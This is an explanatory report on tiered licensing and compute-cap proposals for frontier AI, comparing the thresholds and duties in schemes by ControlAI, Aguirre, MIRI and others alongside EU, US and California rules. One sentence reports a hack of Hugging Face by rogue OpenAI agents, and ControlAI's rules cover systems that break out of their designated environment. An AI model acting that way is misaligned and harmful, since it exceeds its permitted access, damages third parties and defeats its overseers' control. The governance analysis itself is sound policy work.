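# What international licensing proposals for frontier AI require at each tier

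## How a tiered licensing scheme works

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train in very large data centres. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several proposals for an international agreement on developing such models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most of them begin to regulate at a certain amount of computation. Some set a single threshold with one set of requirements. Others add a second threshold, above which only an international institution may build models, and some add a third, above which nobody may.

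### Tiers, triggers and duties

A tier is a class of AI systems, training runs or facilities that all carry the same duties. The trigger is the measured fact that puts something in a tier: the computation used to train a model, the number of chips in a building, a company's revenue, or a dangerous ability that testers have found. The obligation is what the people responsible must do as a result.

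Obligations differ in how much they leave to the developer's discretion. The lowest tier is exempt and carries no duties. The next requires notification, which means telling an authority about a particular event. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, requires a developer of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days. Registration goes further by creating a standing record of a training run, model or facility. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops that two Washington think tanks held on frontier regulation, compare it to corporations registering in the states where they do business. The developer doesn't need anyone's consent, but nobody may legally use, buy or sell an unregistered model.

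A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity begins and can later withdraw. Unlike registration, which lets a developer proceed unless the authority intervenes, licensing makes the developer wait for approval. The top tier is prohibition, often in the form of a compute cap, a level of computation that no one may exceed. Writers tend to call the whole scheme "licensing", although only one tier is a licence in the strict sense.

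Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identifies three activities that could each require a licence: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In Smith's example of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Each licence could carry its own conditions, such as protection against theft, tests at intervals during training, or monitoring after release. A regulator could also combine all three into a single licence. Smith argues against licensing only deployment because some of the danger comes earlier. If a data centre is badly secured, a rival state can steal the model before its developer applies to release it.

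Toner and Fist, whose workshops took place when regulation of frontier models was only starting, were more doubtful about licences. They judged a licence to train too difficult to implement because developers had no settled good practice in risk management, agencies had little expertise, and a heavy burden might push developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. Experience can solve the first two problems but not the third, which affects the upper tiers of any scheme because heavier duties give developers more incentive to avoid them.

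### Counting computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s comparable to the car's speed.

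The two quantities connect in a simple way:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes it a convenient unit (the "H100-equivalent"). A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^25 FLOP they need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The other combinations follow by moving the decimal point:

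| Training compute | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

A developer can do the same training run with fewer chips by taking longer, so a trigger based on total compute and one based on speed cover different cases. The 2023 US executive order had both. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it covered training runs above a set total and clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. That speed equals 100,000 H100s at their peak, enough to finish a 10^26-operation training run in about a month. A developer with a tenth of those chips could finish the same run in under ten months and stay well below the cluster threshold.

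*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for which compute to count, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of artificial training data. California's law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Developers can also derive small models from large ones, either by training on the large model's outputs or by storing its numbers less precisely. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission includes the larger model's compute when it decides whether the rules for general-purpose models cover such a derivative. Without a rule like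 this, a developer could train one large model and then release smaller models derived from it that fall below every threshold.

### Why compute is the first filter

Compute is useful as a licensing trigger mainly because developers can estimate it before they train a model, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A drafter can therefore use it to regulate training, and not only release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that compute is indispensable for training, that it is an objective number, and that others can verify it afterwards. Because training at the frontier costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold also excludes universities and small firms without a written exemption.

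Compute is also physical. Large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, where governments can intervene. Scholefield and colleagues consider the alternatives less suitable because model architecture is hard to quantify, training data quality has no standard measure, and parameter count tracks compute but is harder to monitor.

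Compute matters to a licensing scheme because it is connected with danger through scaling laws, observed regularities in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities also rise, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but this is of limited help to regulators because many real harms are also all-or-nothing.

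Compute is still only a proxy for risk. A large model may be harmless, while a smaller one may be dangerous because its developer found a more efficient method or because improvements after the main training run added a lot of ability for little extra computation. More efficient methods also make any fixed threshold go out of date. Toner and Fist point to specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Advanced versions of these could pose serious risks while looking nothing like the general-purpose systems that drafters have in mind. Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model, which for a popular service can exceed the training total many times over.

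People also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. AI developers would have similar reasons to manipulate their figures, and few people could currently catch them. Ansari finds that the EU and US thresholds both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

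The usual conclusion, which seems right, is that compute should determine which models get closer scrutiny and other criteria should determine what happens next. Compute is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. A scheme that bans every model above a compute threshold relies on compute as a proxy for risk much more than one that uses the same threshold to require tests.

### The national thresholds

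The international proposals start from compute thresholds set in three national or state measures. The EU's AI Act sets the lowest. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

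The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). An amending regulation of May 2026 postponed other deadlines in the Act, for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence to train a model, but the Commission can later evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Because a provider can start without permission but may later lose access to the market, the Act falls between the registration and licensing tiers.

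President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the US threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher, and required developers above it to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the order lasted under fifteen months and, as Ansari concedes, nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a developer trying to mislead.

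California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it has two tiers. Anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers.

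California's law is in force and requires no licence. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that it sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as a deliberate choice, with companies designing their own precautions and disclosing the evidence while the state gathers the information it needs for later policy. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own transparency laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In November 2026 the California Governor's office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommends mandatory standards, independent testing at every stage and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

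### Why an international agreement

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers want an agreement between states in addition to national law. Checking compliance probably requires several countries, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Harms from AI cross borders. And states that compete with each other may neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

The few countries that control the chips can slow others down without a treaty, but to know what others are doing they need those countries' cooperation, or at least their consent to checks. The United States has tried acting without a treaty since 2022, with export controls that restrict advanced chips for China and extend to the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Ansari points out that the controls by themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, to detect diversion through third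 countries, or to stop a restricted customer from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere.

There is now some evidence for the second reason. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that incidents such as the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are often international and likely to recur. Competition is the hardest of the three to deal with, because it gives governments a reason both to want an agreement and to refuse one. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has little to gain from restraining its own companies, which is why these proposals go into so much detail about verification.

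No international licensing scheme for frontier AI is in force as of December 2026. In April, Ansari described the existing proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and most developments since then have been statements rather than new institutions. In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. It calls on UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU supports the idea of an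 international monitoring body, but the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

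## The main proposals and their tiers

Few of the published proposals specify how much compute triggers each requirement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in some detail and found compute thresholds in only four. The other four focus on how to check compliance and don't set a threshold.

The four proposals that give numbers for their tiers come from ControlAI, a campaign group; Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI; and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a fifth scheme, with tiers but no numbers, at the end of their review of earlier proposals.

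The caps in these schemes range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold gap seems to come mostly from different aims, rather than from a technical dispute about where danger starts. ControlAI and Aguirre would let developers keep building frontier models under supervision, with the cap as a backstop. MIRI and Al Ramiah's group would stop most frontier development, with the cap as the main rule.

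### Earlier drafts

Much of this goes back to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published two papers. One was a draft treaty. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a post by one of its drafters, the main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a certain amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues give that amount as 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about two days. The other paper, *Taking Control*, would let only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" build models above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.)

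Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* set two compute thresholds. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute published a table of safety tiers in October 2023. A year later the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a framework convention with three classes of risk and no compute figures. Projects whose risk passed a "tolerable" level would move to an international laboratory, and those above an "unacceptable" level would have to stop until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

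These drafts now matter mainly as precursors to *A Narrow Path*, the ControlAI plan that Miotti and Bilge later wrote with two co-authors. Its thresholds are far higher than those they had proposed separately. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Bilge's treaty would have banned, would need only a licence under *A Narrow Path*.

### Schemes that license frontier models

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for at least 20 years. Individual countries could adopt the first rules immediately. International institutions would come later, to keep rivalry between states from undoing those rules.

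ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for national governments, proposes three licences. A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100 H100s. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically if the application adds no significant capability. This is close to Smith's division into hardware, training and deployment, except that Smith's deployment licence applies to the company that offers the finished model rather than to those who build on it.

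The brief mentions no caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's caps as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for speed.

Under ControlAI's rules, the regulator could also act against a system of any size if it surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, breaks out of its designated environment or improves other AI systems, or if its developer has no safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Read literally, the rule about safety cases would cover every AI system in the country, which is hard to reconcile with a training licence that starts at 10^25 FLOP. The rule is presumably meant for a narrower group of systems, but the brief does not define that group.

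*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has the related aim of preventing superintelligence and holding back AGI until developers can show that they control it. In the meantime, companies would build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control. The essay separates development that governments should prohibit from development that they should manage. A prohibition needs a precise, verifiable definition, so Aguirre bases it on compute, capping training at 10^27 FLOP and running a model at 10^20 FLOP/s. Below these caps, where management has to deal with grey areas, the tiers depend on what a model can do.

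Aguirre sorts models by three properties. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, because it takes complex actions without much human oversight. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is strong in generality. AlphaFold is strong in intelligence, which here means matching human experts at the tasks a model does best. The number of strong properties determines the risk tier (RT):

- RT-0, strong in none: no duties.
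- RT-1, strong in one: no duties during training, and possibly a safety case before release.
- RT-2, strong in two: registration for training, then a safety case and independent audits before release.
- RT-3, strong in all three: a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training, and the safety case must meet a stricter standard.
- RT-4, above either compute cap: prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap.

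The training duties in RT-2 and RT-3 depend on the abilities of the finished model, so a developer has to predict the model's tier before training it. A developer that guesses too low could end up with an RT-3 model after only registering it. Aguirre's compute rules partly address this problem. Developers would have to report the computation of every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, whatever its abilities, and in the essay's example rollout, every training run above 10^25 FLOP goes into a government database.

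Aguirre also proposes changes to liability law, because they could take effect sooner than a new regulator. Anyone who builds or operates a system strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could hold every company in the chain responsible and leave them to divide the cost. A developer could return to ordinary liability either by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps (10^26 FLOP or less). In practice, the threshold would create another tier, in which a company may train a larger model but takes on more of the legal risk.

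Aguirre does not expect the compute cap to be enough on its own. The essay calls compute limits blunt and says that, unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. No system trained by March 2025 had reached the cap of 10^27 FLOP, so it would not be the main constraint on most developers.

Aguirre also endorses ControlAI's plan, but calls it more centralised, with all frontier development passing through a single international body, and thinks it would take more political will. This suggests that the licences in ControlAI's national brief are only a first stage. That stage fits the category of licensing schemes, but what would follow fits it less clearly.

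The *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, has a single compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and could supplement it with other measures. Above it, a developer must let public bodies audit its models during development and must undergo audits of its security and management. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, governments must ensure that development pauses. The treaty has no compute cap, and it is called "conditional" because a pause depends on what the auditors find.

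The treaty is closer to a licensing scheme than to a cap, because a developer that keeps satisfying the auditors can train a model of any size. It is not strictly licensing, though, since the published provisions do not require a developer to get permission before starting. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike the earlier drafts, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

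### Schemes that mainly cap development

MIRI's thresholds are much lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. They considered government licensing, citing Smith's paper as one example, but chose a halt because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a parallel text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with some nearly identical definitions and a different name for the supervising body.

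The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer may train only if its government reports the run in advance and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, the developer needs no approval.

Koopmanschap and Barten classify the middle tier as monitoring, and MIRI calls its lower edge the "Monitored Threshold", but it is licensing in the ordinary sense, because a developer cannot start training without written approval and two rival governments can each veto it. The scheme still belongs with the caps because it licenses only medium-sized models and bans frontier ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap.

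A lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not recall copies already downloaded, but it could forbid large upgrades to them. The definition of post-training is wider than this purpose requires, because it also covers new models.

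Under the agreement, anyone who exceeds the thresholds without authorisation is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would need to prove the size of the run but not the developer's intentions. The coalition's technical body may make exceptions to the ban and authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations.

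In addition to its compute tiers, MIRI's agreement restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and it allows only approved techniques in the monitored runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that capping compute alone would let models keep improving through better algorithms.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest tier structure. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it sets a single training threshold, with a ban above 10^25 FLOP and no regulated band below it. Koopmanschap is one of the paper's eight authors, so the comparison probably has the figure right. PauseAI, a campaign group, had already used the same number as the point where regulation starts.

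Besides its single threshold, the paper includes customer checks by compute providers, limits on chip production, export controls and tracking of newly produced chips. These duties fall on the companies that make, sell and house the hardware. A developer below 10^25 FLOP could train without its own licence, but its cloud provider could still ask it to identify itself.

### The thresholds side by side

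In the table, the monitored band is the range between a scheme's lower line and its cap, where developers may train models under supervision.

| Scheme | Lower line, training | Duty in the monitored band | Cap, training | Speed and cluster lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence | 10^27 FLOP | Compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; cap at 10^19 FLOP/s |
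| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | Registration and compute reporting; further duties by risk tier | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting above 10^18 FLOP/s; cap at 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, written approval, monitoring | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Declared, monitored site above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | None | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
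| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to safety institutes | Audits of models, security and governance | None; pause if risk is unacceptable | None |

ControlAI, Aguirre and MIRI each propose a monitored band of training compute whose upper limit is 100 times its lower one, but MIRI's band starts and ends a thousand times lower than the other two. MIRI's cap is a tenth of the threshold at which ControlAI starts requiring a training licence, so MIRI would ban every new model that needs such a licence under ControlAI's scheme. At 10^25 FLOP, licensing begins under ControlAI's proposal, reporting begins under Aguirre's, and training must stop under that of Al Ramiah's group.

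Koopmanschap and Barten's lists of policies support the split between licensing and capping. Of the eight proposals they cover, only ControlAI's and Aguirre's include licences for developers or users. MIRI's agreement, like both of these, requires an authority to approve certain training runs in advance, but it does not license companies themselves. The customer checks appear in both ControlAI's licensing plan and Al Ramiah's capping plan, so whether a scheme uses licences or caps does not determine what data centres must do under it.

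The speed and cluster lines measure different things. ControlAI's lower line applies to a data centre, while MIRI's line of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips that are in one place or networked together. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a finished AI system may run, because Aguirre reasons that speed as well as ability can make an AI dangerous. It does not directly limit how fast a company may train one. Aguirre's line of 10^18 FLOP/s triggers reporting for a running model and, in the example rollout, also identifies clusters whose chips would need regular remote permission to keep computing.

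Where a scheme sets thresholds for both hardware and training, they can reinforce each other. At 40% utilisation, a data centre just below ControlAI's 10^17 FLOP/s threshold would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could hardly reach the training threshold on one unlicensed site. Using somewhat more favourable assumptions about the chips, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their 10^24 FLOP cap. The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the hardware rule protects the ban much better than it protects the lower threshold.

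ControlAI's two caps interact in the same way. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, would need about eight years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the speed cap applies to each training cluster, the largest practical run on one cluster would be nearer 10^26 FLOP, well below the training cap.

### Three training runs

Suppose three developers each plan to train a new model from scratch, using 5 × 10^21, 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. At 40% utilisation, the smallest run would take 16 H100s about nine days, the middle run would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks, and the largest would take 10,000 H100s nearly five months.

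| Scheme | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | Exempt | No training licence | Training licence |
| Aguirre | Below the training line | Below the training line | Registration and reporting; approval if RT-3 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Exempt | Approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Below the cap | Below the cap | Ban |
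| Scholefield and colleagues | Depends on the chosen line | Depends on the chosen line | Depends on the chosen line |

The run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP is below every numerical training threshold in the current schemes, though Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft would have covered it. Small systems are not necessarily exempt under schemes that also use capability to assign tiers. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute but would still be in RT-1 because of its expert-level performance. Aguirre suggests that a system with expert knowledge of viruses should go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

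At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer needs no training licence from ControlAI's regulator. The data centre does need a compute licence, because its 1,000 H100s have a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, which is ten times ControlAI's threshold and equal to Aguirre's. Under MIRI's agreement, the developer must wait for approval from both governments' inspectors. If it used the same computation to retrain a model that existed when the agreement took effect, the agreement would ban the run, because it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training. Bilge's treaty would have reserved even the new model for the international laboratory.

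The schemes disagree most about a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under ControlAI's proposal, a regulator could license it. Aguirre would require the developer to register it, and to get a safety plan approved if the model is likely to be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. MIRI, which caps runs at 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah's group, which caps them at 10^25, would both ban it. Neither the EU nor California currently bans such a run, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but falls below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

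Even with a licence under ControlAI's plan, this developer might not be free to choose its hardware. Ten thousand H100s have a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, which is the plan's speed cap. A competitor with 100,000 H100s could finish an identical run in about two weeks, but it would exceed the cap tenfold. A regulator could therefore approve one company's training run and refuse another's for a model of the same size.

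How the conditional treaty would treat the three example runs depends on a compute threshold that the safety institutes have yet to set. If they chose 10^25 FLOP, as the EU did, the treaty would exempt the two smaller runs and require audits of the largest. If they chose MIRI's 10^22 FLOP, it would also require audits of the middle run. The treaty would not prohibit a run for its size alone under either threshold.

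### How firm the numbers are

Scher and colleagues call their figures their best guess and say that readers should treat them "only as guesses". They say negotiators would revise the figures and might move them from the main text into annexes. Aguirre presents the caps as starting values, "adjustable as appropriate", and says that a larger or smaller training cap might be justified once people better understand how ability grows with compute. ControlAI's brief gives its thresholds without a similar warning, though it would have a safety board define them. Scholefield and colleagues don't name a figure.

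So the difference between, say, 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 means little in any of these texts. The order of the tiers and the duties attached to them were chosen more carefully. The rough level of a cap is also meaningful, because MIRI chose a cap below the leading models of 2025 and Aguirre chose one above them.

Some schemes also phase in their duties over time. Aguirre's example rollout begins with the US government asking companies to pause any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP and the hardware rules follow within about a year. Negotiations with China and other chip-making countries and a new international agency come next, followed by legally binding computation limits in all the member states. MIRI also describes a staged version of its agreement, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. A plan by Haydn Belfield goes furthest, adding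 duties in phases instead of by tier, so it has no tiers to put in the table. The tables above show the full design of the tiered schemes, and a developer would face much less in the first year of any of them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and describe both as near the frontier. Like DeepSeek-V3, these models are above MIRI's cap but below the 10^25 thresholds proposed by ControlAI, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah's group. A training run with twice the compute of gpt-oss-120B's would reach those thresholds too. Outsiders could not classify every model this way, because public data supports confident estimates of training compute for only some of them.

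## Exempt and lightly regulated tiers

Drafters have used four devices to keep small developers out of agreements meant for frontier companies. A compute floor exempts training runs below a set number of operations. A capability floor exempts systems that can't do much, regardless of how much computation went into them. Automatic approval still requires a licence but grants it to anyone whose work adds no significant capability. Relief from strict liability leaves developers liable for harm under ordinary law. These devices protect different people, so a university group exempt under one can have duties under another.

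### The compute floor and the 16-chip limit

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the exemption for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, the lowest such threshold in any current scheme. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines this exemption with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many.

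Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owners network them to work on a job together. H100s often come in servers of eight, so two servers are exactly at the limit and three in one building exceed it. Under the networking rule, two universities with 16 chips each would lose their exemption if they pooled them over the internet for a single run. Owners also may not rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

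A university group with two of these servers would get 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | What starts at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | Advance approval (MIRI) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | Ban on further training of older models (MIRI) |
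| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | Ban on all training (MIRI) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | Training licence (ControlAI); reporting (Aguirre); ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |

Scher and colleagues' own estimates are about 40% as long, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that lets the chips run about twice as fast.

A group could do a 10^22 FLOP training run on rented chips. With 1,000 H100s, the run would take seven hours. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which implies about $10,000 for one of 10^22.

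Researchers commonly estimate a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. By that rule, the exemption limit of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so training a copy of that 2020 model from scratch would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. AlphaFold is well inside the exemption because it used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which is less than 10^22 FLOP.

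### Why MIRI set its thresholds so low

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence. Scaling laws can't be used to work this out, because they predict error rather than practical abilities and assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

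The two main thresholds rest on different assumptions. MIRI assumes that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The 10^22 threshold is harder to set safely because nobody checks the methods in an exempt run. It has to remain too little compute for superintelligence even if someone uses better algorithms from illegal research. That seems a good reason for a wide gap between the thresholds, though not for a hundredfold gap in particular.

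MIRI had other reasons to set a low threshold. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, while the compute needed for a given ability kept falling.

There were also reasons to set a higher cap, since a low one gives up useful AI and large runs are easier to detect than small ones. MIRI gave detection little weight, and it concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. But it set the floor high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models of that size have so far seemed innocuous.

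A reader commenting on MIRI's post pointed out that the cap is a tenth of the EU's legal threshold and a hundredth of California's. The reader sympathised with the proposal but expected officials to dismiss it as outside the range of acceptable policy, and suspected that the official thresholds reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis. MIRI agreed, replying that the post had concentrated on the safety analysis and that it hoped current regulators, as well as future treaty negotiators, would find this useful.

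That reply does not solve the political problem. But the contrast with existing law is slightly overstated, because regulators have set thresholds below 10^24 for lighter duties. President Biden's revoked order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. MIRI's scheme is new in that it bans training at a level where governments have so far required only paperwork.

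Another reader objected that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, no authority could enforce a compute floor low enough to matter, and a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one. A single H100 can perform that much computation in about 27 hours. MIRI proposes to address better algorithms by restricting the research that produces them, and those restrictions affect academics even when their compute use is below the floor.

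### Floors based on capability

The Future of Life Institute (2023) published a table of safety levels whose bottom tier carries no duties. The table gives two examples for that tier, a language model from 2018 and a system that only plays chess. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) replaced those levels with a count of how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system. Aguirre's essay uses the same count. Systems with none of the three are unregulated, on the reasoning that burdens on low-risk systems would only limit their benefits.

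The institute puts GPT-3 in Risk Tier 1 (RT-1) with AlphaFold, because GPT-3 was general but not very competent. Their developers would need no permission to start training and would have no duties during it, whereas MIRI's proposal puts GPT-3 in its monitored band. For release, the institute's February 2025 version requires national authorities to audit every RT-1 system, with testers trying to make it misbehave. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, published a month later, replaces the audit with a possible safety case, depending on risk and use.

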